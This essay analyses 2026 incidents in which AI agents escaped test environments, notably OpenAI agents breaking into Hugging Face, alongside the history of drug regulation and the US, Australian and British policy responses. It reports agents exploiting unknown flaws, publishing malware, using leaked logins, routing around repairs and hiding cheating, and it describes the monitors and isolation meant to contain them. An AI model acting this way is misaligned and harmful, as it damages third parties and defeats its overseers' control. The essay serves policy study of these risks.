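By mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) was describing escapes during testing as a problem for several leading AI companies. That month, CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Whether anyone failed to learn from OpenAI depends partly on which incidents happened after 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role in the break-in.

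| Who ran or commissioned the test | What happened | Before or after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Before |
| Anthropic | Claude models reached real systems in four incidents | Almost certainly before |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | After, on 25–28 July |
| Meta | A model hacked another company | Unclear; public in August |
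| Google | Gemini hacked three companies | Unclear; public in September |

Anthropic's review of its earlier tests first turned up three incidents, and a later search found a fourth. Lemieux and Abouzeid explain that an outside partner had built all four tests and that the instructions wrongly told the models they had no internet access.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 computers installed. The agent then used login details leaked from one of those computers to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In another incident, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped when it recognised that its target was a real company.

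The UK institute's test began four days after OpenAI's announcement, which left very little time to learn from a failure that OpenAI itself did not yet fully understand. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 35 runs. The institute had switched on internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do.

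The incidents looked alike from outside but had different causes. OpenAI's agents got past barriers by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, Anthropic's partner left a connection open by mistake, and the UK institute allowed the connection on purpose. Copying OpenAI's repairs alone would not have prevented a partner's configuration mistake.

The one weakness all three organisations shared was running their tests without some of the safeguards that protect public products. Tests run this way need stronger barriers around them, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the barriers failed.

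### What changed after July

OpenAI has described its changes in the most detail. In July, agents working on separate tasks had access to a shared software store that was connected to the internet. By August, OpenAI was removing vulnerable shared services and redesigning its network so that breaking into one part would not open a route to the internet. By November, it was training its frontier models without an internet connection, and an automatic system stopped the work if monitoring detected that a model had got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

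Before the break-in, OpenAI's automated monitors read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the monitoring covered all internal work involving tools.

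OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. In June the test carried on because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Now the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Once someone orders a halt, the system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

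The reviews a model must pass before work on it continues are also changing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally with a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that equally rigorous ones will be hard to write for AI. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out alignment tests and close monitoring for models that the company's employees use, since a model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it.

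These changes are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running it. Companies will be tempted to cut that cost after a few years without a disaster, much as NASA turned its attention back to launch schedules.

### Whether the changes work

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test. OpenAI also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software controls used in ChatGPT. It already had those protections in July but had not applied them to the test.

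When Anthropic repeated the situations in which its models had misbehaved, its newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the companies' experiments can't show which safeguard made the difference, because the experiments changed several things at once in one setting.

The escape at OpenAI on 20 September was a better test because nobody had staged it. An agent again got past the barriers, so the isolation added since July had failed. Monitoring had improved much more clearly, since staff received an alert within minutes, whereas in July it took a week.

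Isolation may be the harder problem because AI agents can look for another route when one closes. After OpenAI's repairs in early July, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet almost at once. Unlike engineers who fix a chafed wire in a rocket, an AI company has to prevent the system from finding a way around the repair.

Nobody can yet calculate whether AI tests have become safer overall. Madsen and Desai could count both failed and successful launches, but AI companies have mostly disclosed incidents without saying how many runs passed safely. Among the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, only the UK institute's report gives that number, and it covers four days in July.

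## How drug disasters became drug law

A law passed after a failure binds the company's rivals too, and it lasts longer than the company's own repairs, which last only as long as the company keeps them up. The thalidomide disaster led to a major American drug law in 1962, and the withdrawal of Vioxx helped bring about another in 2007. Neither law was simply a response to the failure that led to it, and economists have long disputed whether the 1962 law did more good than harm.

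### Thalidomide and the price hearings

The German company Chemie Grünenthal promoted thalidomide as a sedative without side effects, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA for approval in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug by then.

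Under the 1938 law that followed the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, judged its safety studies inadequate and kept asking for more evidence, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She had still not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Thalidomide caused such deformities in more than 10,000 children worldwide.

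Thalidomide reached American patients without approval because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article by Seidman, reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 whom doctors reported as pregnant, and nobody had to tell them that the drug was experimental. Ten babies had deformities after their mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy. The more common American figure of 17 includes babies whose mothers got the drug overseas, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

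Congress had already been investigating drug companies over prices since 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee began hearings. Witnesses complained that companies made small changes to existing drugs, patented the results and sold them at high prices by exaggerating what the drugs did. A former medical director of a drug company testified that firms "market so many of their failures". Kefauver wanted companies to prove that their drugs worked. He also wanted to limit drug patents, which would have brought prices down. In June 1962, a Senate committee dropped the patent limits and weakened much of the rest of his bill.

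On 15 July 1962 the Washington Post revealed how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market. The FDA credits the news reports with rousing public support for stronger regulation. On 10 October, 87 days after the story and less than a year after Germany took thalidomide off sale, President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, still without the patent limits.

The amendments changed the 1938 system in several ways:

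- Companies had to show by well-controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as showing that it was safe.
- Before testing a drug on people, a company had to give the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. The FDA could change or stop the trial, and the rules required the subjects' consent.
- The FDA no longer faced a deadline after which a drug went on sale automatically.
- Advertisements could claim only the effects that the FDA had accepted, and had to summarise the side effects.

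Critics of the FDA find it odd that a safety scare produced a rule about effectiveness. *Deadly Overcaution*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, points out that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market with its existing powers. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, adds that the FDA had not rejected the drug when the news broke and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide.

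This criticism is right about the effectiveness rule, which came from Kefauver's argument about wasted money, but it leaves out the rules on human trials. Americans had received thalidomide through badly supervised research, and the amendments addressed that problem.

### Vioxx and the 2007 law

Seven weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, the Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on what had gone wrong. David Graham, the FDA researcher who had reported the drug's heart risks, told the senators that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx.

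The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to examine the whole drug safety system. The institute reported in September 2006. Its main criticism, according to American Medical News (2007), was that the government lacked a "life-cycle" approach, in which regulators keep studying a drug's risks and benefits for as long as people take it. The FDA could ask, but not require, a company to run further safety studies on a drug already on sale. Companies still had not finished hundreds of studies they had agreed to run.

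President George W. Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act on 27 September 2007, almost three years after the withdrawal. *The FDA Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists its main safety powers. The FDA could now order new studies of a drug already on sale, require changes to its label and impose a binding plan to manage its risks. The law also required the agency to build a system that actively looks for signs of harm instead of waiting for doctors and companies to report them. It expanded the public register of clinical trials and added a database of results, which makes it harder for a company to hide an unfavourable trial.

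Congress passed a drug law in 2007 more because of an FDA funding deadline than because of Vioxx. The FDA relied on fees from the companies whose products it reviewed, and its authority to collect them would run out on 1 October. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010), the two main fee programmes supplied 18 percent of the agency's budget. Congress had to renew them or find the money elsewhere, so supporters of stricter safety rules could attach their proposals to a bill that was almost certain to pass. President Bush signed it four days before the deadline.

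The fees were also part of the safety problem. Congress had created the drug fees in 1992 to speed up reviews, and at first the FDA could spend them only on drugs it had not yet approved. Many people thought this left too little for monitoring drugs already on sale. Later laws let the FDA use the money to monitor a drug after approval, but only for its first three years on the market, and Vioxx was on sale for five. The 2007 law removed the three-year limit and added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years.

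### Why a bill must be ready

Thalidomide and Vioxx both gave new force to proposals that already had sponsors, an example of what John Kingdon called a policy window. Thalidomide made it hard for anyone in Congress to oppose a bill that a committee had just weakened. Kefauver's hearings had already supplied the arguments for the bill's effectiveness rule, and nobody had time to draft an entirely new law in 87 days. After Vioxx, reformers had to wait for the fee renewal, but they used the time to design a remedy that fit the problem more closely.

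The proposals circulating before a failure are therefore a good guide to the law that follows, and this could apply to AI bills too. A disaster can also help pass a proposal that would not have prevented it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that Congress would have passed the effectiveness rule without thalidomide. He also thought the rule had left patients worse off.

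### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new chemical entities, drugs made from a single chemical that nobody had sold before, fell by more than half after 1962.

| Period | New chemical entities per year |
|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39.0 |
| 1955–58 | 42.0 |
| 1959–62 | 43.5 |
| 1963–66 | 17.0 |
| 1967–70 | 15.3 |

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model of how companies decide how many drugs to introduce:

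n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X and P measure prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, and N is the number of drugs already introduced. In a larger market, companies want more drugs to sell, and the more they already have, the smaller the gap left to fill. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that companies closed about two-thirds of this gap each year. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 16, and Peltzman blamed the law for the whole difference.

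Fewer new drugs could still have been good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that didn't work, so if many of the drugs introduced before 1962 were useless, their average market share should have fallen over time. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had the same average share of their markets, 8.3 percent, after four years as after one.

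He put a value on the missing drugs by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. On a straight-line demand curve, this is the area of a triangle:

surplus = ½ × (highest price − actual price) × market share × total sales

Prices here are multiples of the price of older drugs of the same type. Before the law, the highest price any buyer would pay for a new drug was 1.872 and the actual price was 1.199. New drugs had a 12.59 percent share of markets worth about $1.22 billion a year, which gives a consumer surplus of about $52 million a year. The same calculation for the years after the law gives about $10 million. The difference of $42 million is the annual loss from the drugs missing from a single year. Peltzman treated this loss as permanent because those drugs would have stayed useful. At an interest rate of 10 percent,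 its present value is $420 million.

After adjustments, he estimated the cost at $300 million to $400 million for each year the law was in force, plus about $50 million because old drugs faced less competition. He put the savings on ineffective drugs at $100 million to $150 million at most, and probably less than half of that. He concluded that the overall effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions each year.

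One of Peltzman's own checks is more favorable to the law. He counted the drugs that the American Medical Association's ratings suggested might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper drug. They made up 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20 percent), but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70 (just under 10 percent). Peltzman cautioned that the difference was not quite large enough to rule out chance. He also estimated that the money wasted on doubtful drugs was about a third of the benefit from new drugs in both periods.

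### What his critics said

In 1973 a Senate subcommittee under Gaylord Nelson called Peltzman to testify. By Seidman's account, Nelson and his staff mostly wanted to discredit him, but some of the objections were serious.

The FDA correctly said that the decline in new drugs had started before the amendments. New chemical entities fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, but Peltzman's model accounts for almost all of that fall and predicts a recovery that did not happen. The FDA also said that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the choice of important drugs was subjective and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant change.

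Nelson's objection to using sales as a measure of medical value is harder to answer. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it at all. If doctors keep prescribing a useless drug because they never learn that it doesn't work, its market share will hold steady and it will count as a success under Peltzman's test. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients often can't tell whether a drug worked or the patients got better on their own, which is the reason for requiring controlled trials.

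Nelson also demanded the name of one important drug that Britons could get and Americans could not. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two British heart drugs. Both suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate the American alternative. But the American delay protected people from practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens and was withdrawn from general use by its maker in the mid-1970s.

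The best criticism of the method came from the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, who also thought the law had reduced innovation. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, they observed that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. But companies might have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, better science had made safety testing more thorough and expensive, and thalidomide itself must have made companies and doctors more careful. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Nelson's subcommittee that the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

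Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. British companies faced the same scientific limits, and thalidomide had done far more harm in Britain, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. After a fuller statistical analysis, Grabowski's team estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

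This probably underestimates the law's effect, because the calculation treats the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. Britain had introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. Still, the comparison suggests that other causes explain much of the American decline, so Peltzman was probably right that the law contributed to it but wrong to blame the law for all of it.

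None of this settles whether the law did more good than harm. Peltzman's 1973 article leaves out safety, the concern that led to the law. In a separate study, which Seidman describes as highly speculative, Peltzman concluded that the law had not yet improved safety significantly. He argued that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major new treatments sooner. But nobody knows how many disasters the trial rules have prevented, and preventing even one on the scale of thalidomide could change the answer.

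### Why a regulator may delay too long

A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a useful one. Both mistakes can kill people, but the victims of a harmful drug are much easier to find. Their families can testify, and reporters can trace the harm to a particular decision. A patient who dies for lack of a drug still under review usually doesn't know the drug exists.

Suppose a year's delay in approving a drug would lead to 100 deaths, while approving it today carries a 10 percent chance of killing 500 people, a danger that another year of tests would reveal. Approval today would cause 50 deaths on average, fewer than delay, so the FDA should approve the drug. Now suppose officials take full blame for deaths caused by the drug but only a fifth of the blame for deaths caused by delay. They then count delay as 20 deaths and approval as 50, so they wait. In this example,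 they will choose delay whenever they take less than half the blame for the deaths it causes.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, believed that Congress had created this imbalance. He said that hearings criticising a drug's approval had been too frequent to count, but that his staff could not find a single hearing in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman points to the same bias in mine safety, where people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but much less per life on making mines safer.

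The FDA's record after thalidomide partly fits. Grabowski and colleagues' rough figures show the average approval time for a new drug rising from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Between 1968 and 1972, the FDA approved no new heart drugs. FDA staff told Seidman that this was largely due to one official, who distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. In 1974, the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some of the drugs unavailable in the United States would have been improvements.

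The FDA also faced pressure to approve drugs. In the same period, 11 FDA scientists complained that their superiors harassed them when they questioned a drug but supported them when they recommended approval. A government inquiry later found that senior officials had sidelined reviewers who were hostile to the industry, though not on the industry's orders. Victims of delay can also make themselves visible, as people with AIDS and their supporters did in 1988 when they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The fee law of 1992 added to the pressure by giving the agency targets for finishing its reviews.

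### Approvals and warnings after Vioxx

Annual approval totals are weak evidence that blame for Vioxx made the FDA more cautious. Approvals fell from 36 new drugs in 2004 to 20 in 2005 and 18 in 2007, but 2004 was an unusually high starting point. The FDA had approved only 17 in 2002, before anyone was blaming it for Vioxx. The totals also depend on how many drugs companies submit.

The effect on warnings is clearer, at least for similar painkillers, because the FDA's April 2005 warnings also covered drugs that stayed on sale. From 2007, the agency could also order label changes that it previously had to negotiate with the company.

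There is also evidence that haste causes some of the FDA's mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study of new drug approval times from 1950 to 2004 by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues. They found that after the fee law the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a reviewer short of time may approve a drug despite the risk of blame.

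The 1962 law had abolished the FDA's deadline, but the 2007 law renewed the fees and the system of review targets that came with them. Its extra safeguards were monitoring, compulsory studies and warnings after a drug's approval. These should reduce the harm from a mistaken approval, provided the FDA notices the problem and uses its powers in time.

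## What governments did after the July 2026 break-in

When OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026, several AI proposals were already circulating in Congress, much as drug bills had been pending in 1937 and 1962. By early December, none of the main proposals had become law. California had passed two AI safety laws and was suing OpenAI, Australia was planning stricter rules, and the British prime minister wanted an international agreement. Other events also influenced most of these decisions, so it is hard to tell how much the break-in contributed.

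### The bills in Congress

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency such as a loss of control. A company would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

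Lieu and Moran had probably started before the news broke, since two days is very little time to draft such a bill and find a co-sponsor in the other party. The idea dates back to at least 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill-switch requirement, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

The U.S. government had another recent reason to consider switching models off. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

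The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 3 September, is easier to connect with the break-in. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) presents it as a response to the growing number of incidents involving rogue agents. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the government, a year to produce security standards for organisations that deploy AI agents, covering tamper-proof logs of what agents do and a constantly updated inventory of every agent in use. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Its supporters included the security company Palo Alto Networks, which could expect more business if companies had to track their agents more closely.

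Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced their bill in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley was already known for bills to hold AI companies responsible for their systems (Roll Call, *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, 2025). The 2026 incidents gave the two senators a new argument for the bill. In a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they wrote that attacks by rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do.

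The broadest House bill, the Frontier Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and say whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". In exchange, it would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In August, IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* described the pair as leading work on the bill.

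Other senators disagreed about how far to go. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a kill switch that companies would control instead of the government. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* on 15 September that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on either proposal or on Hawley's bill.

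### The Senate talks

The proposal with the best chance of passing was an unpublished bill that three senators were negotiating: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

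*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms of a draft Senate bill, which Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

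Disagreement over how far the bill should go had resurfaced by 11 September, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November elections.

That same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass his AI Safety Board bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had another bill pending, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI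 agents.

Several of the proposals would have done little about the July break-in itself:

| Proposal | Origin | Likely effect on a similar break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch bill (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Officials could order a shutdown, but OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced 3 September 2026 | Better logs could expose rogue agents sooner, but the standards are mostly voluntary and may not cover a developer's own tests |
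| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Introduced September 2025 | Government testers might find the dangerous behaviour first |
| Frontier Act | Under way by August 2026 | Little direct effect, since OpenAI already published safety rules |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Based on a bill from the previous Congress | The power to block a release would not stop an internal test, though the duty of care might apply |

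An unreleased model was behind most of the attack, so blocking its release would not have prevented the damage. A law aimed at that problem would have to regulate what AI companies do before release, as the FDA's rules on human trials have done for drug companies since 1962.

### The September hearing

Hawley pursued the break-in more directly than any other member of Congress. By 10 September he had sent 16 questions about it to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told him that the Senate subcommittee Hawley chairs planned to investigate. The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

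Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, far more than the 1,200 or so on the message board. He told the senators that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' effort to hide their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". He recommended independent evaluations while a company is still developing a model and using it internally. This recommendation fits the July case better than most of the bills do.

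Hawley focused on liability. The day before, he had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users that deploy an agent to commit crimes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained why that might be necessary. Victims can already sue for negligence or a defective product, but criminal laws often require proof that a person intended the crime, and no person intended the attack on Hugging Face. Ohm favoured strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents injure or kill someone or damage critical infrastructure. That rule might not have covered the July break-in, which injured nobody.

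### Lawsuits and California's new laws

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a campaign group, sued OpenAI in a California court over the break-in, alleging that the company had broken the state's existing computer-access law. The group asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it acknowledged that the breach was serious.

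California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, which bears on whether the attack was foreseeable. An order in either case would bind only OpenAI, but a ruling on when developers are responsible for their agents' actions would also be a warning to its rivals.

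On 9 September, California's Governor Newsom also signed two AI safety bills, which LaCasse describes. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Neither requires a kill switch. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the break-in did not inspire them, though it may have made them easier to sign.

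### President Trump's statements

President Donald Trump opposed new AI laws at first and later softened his language. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The export controls on Anthropic in June are some evidence of that power, but American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users.

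On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety commitment that he called "morally binding". On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

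His tone changed more than his policy. He never endorsed a binding law, and his administration preferred to make arrangements directly with companies. In August the White House had given a few technology companies an unpublished outline of a voluntary security framework. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked to see it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain it.

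### Australia and Britain

Australia was responding to a different failure. In June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, when the Hugging Face break-in was already known. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning a crackdown. Australia's reaction fits Birkland's point that harm to a particular community gives somebody a reason to demand action, since the breached system belonged to the government.

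On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham also planned to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles first.

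Burnham's main argument was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a much larger worry than the July break-in. He needs the agreement of governments that may not want a compact. Sabin noted that American officials had urged other G20 members at a meeting in early September to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

### How much the break-in did

People involved in the Senate talks said their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, rather than the break-in, according to LaCasse, who cites Semafor. Coxon warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out at about the same time, and Solender describes a burst of bipartisan activity in the week that followed.

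The timing supports this account. The break-in had been public for seven weeks before the talks sped up. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI scheduled for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, and the break-in did not change his mind.

But Congress was away for much of those seven weeks. OpenAI and METR also did not publish their detailed reports until 26 August, two weeks before the talks picked up, so senators had much more information available when they returned than when they left.

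The break-in may also have made people more willing to believe Coxon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a witness at the September hearing, had left OpenAI in 2024 with similar worries, and no federal law followed. By September 2026, anyone who doubted that AI agents could escape their developers' control had to account for the Hugging Face break-in. We can't tell from this comparison how much the break-in mattered, because AI had also become far more capable in those two years.

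The break-in's influence is clearest where officials named it. Hawley's inquiry and both lawsuits were about the break-in. The Stop Rogue AI Act and the September hearing responded to a group of incidents, of which it was the best known. It was at most one of several causes of the Senate talks, since Anthropic's own break-ins became public on 30 July and other incidents followed. This fits O'Donovan's finding about accumulated experience.

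### Why Congress stalled

Republicans most often cited competition with China as their reason for caution. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, said at the hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents run free.

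Whichever of them is right about China, the argument applies mainly to proposals that would slow development, such as Sanders's. It is a weaker reason to reject tamper-proof logs or government tests.

The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws predated the break-in and was harder to settle. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI, after the collapse of a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years. Both the Senate draft and the Frontier Act would also override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed this if the federal standard was too weak. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, according to Sunil (2026) in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. A weak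 federal law that overrode state laws could leave the public with less protection than no federal law, especially in California.

The elections left little time to pass a bill, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after election day. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so they need support from both parties. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, doubted that any proposal was ready for a vote. Three senators who wanted a bill still hadn't agreed on a text, and the lack of time doesn't explain why. Cruz complained on 29 September that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement".

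AI companies lobbied for different things. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government prohibit a model's release or use only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Nothing known about the July break-in comes close to that threshold. A judge in Washington would decide whether to block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

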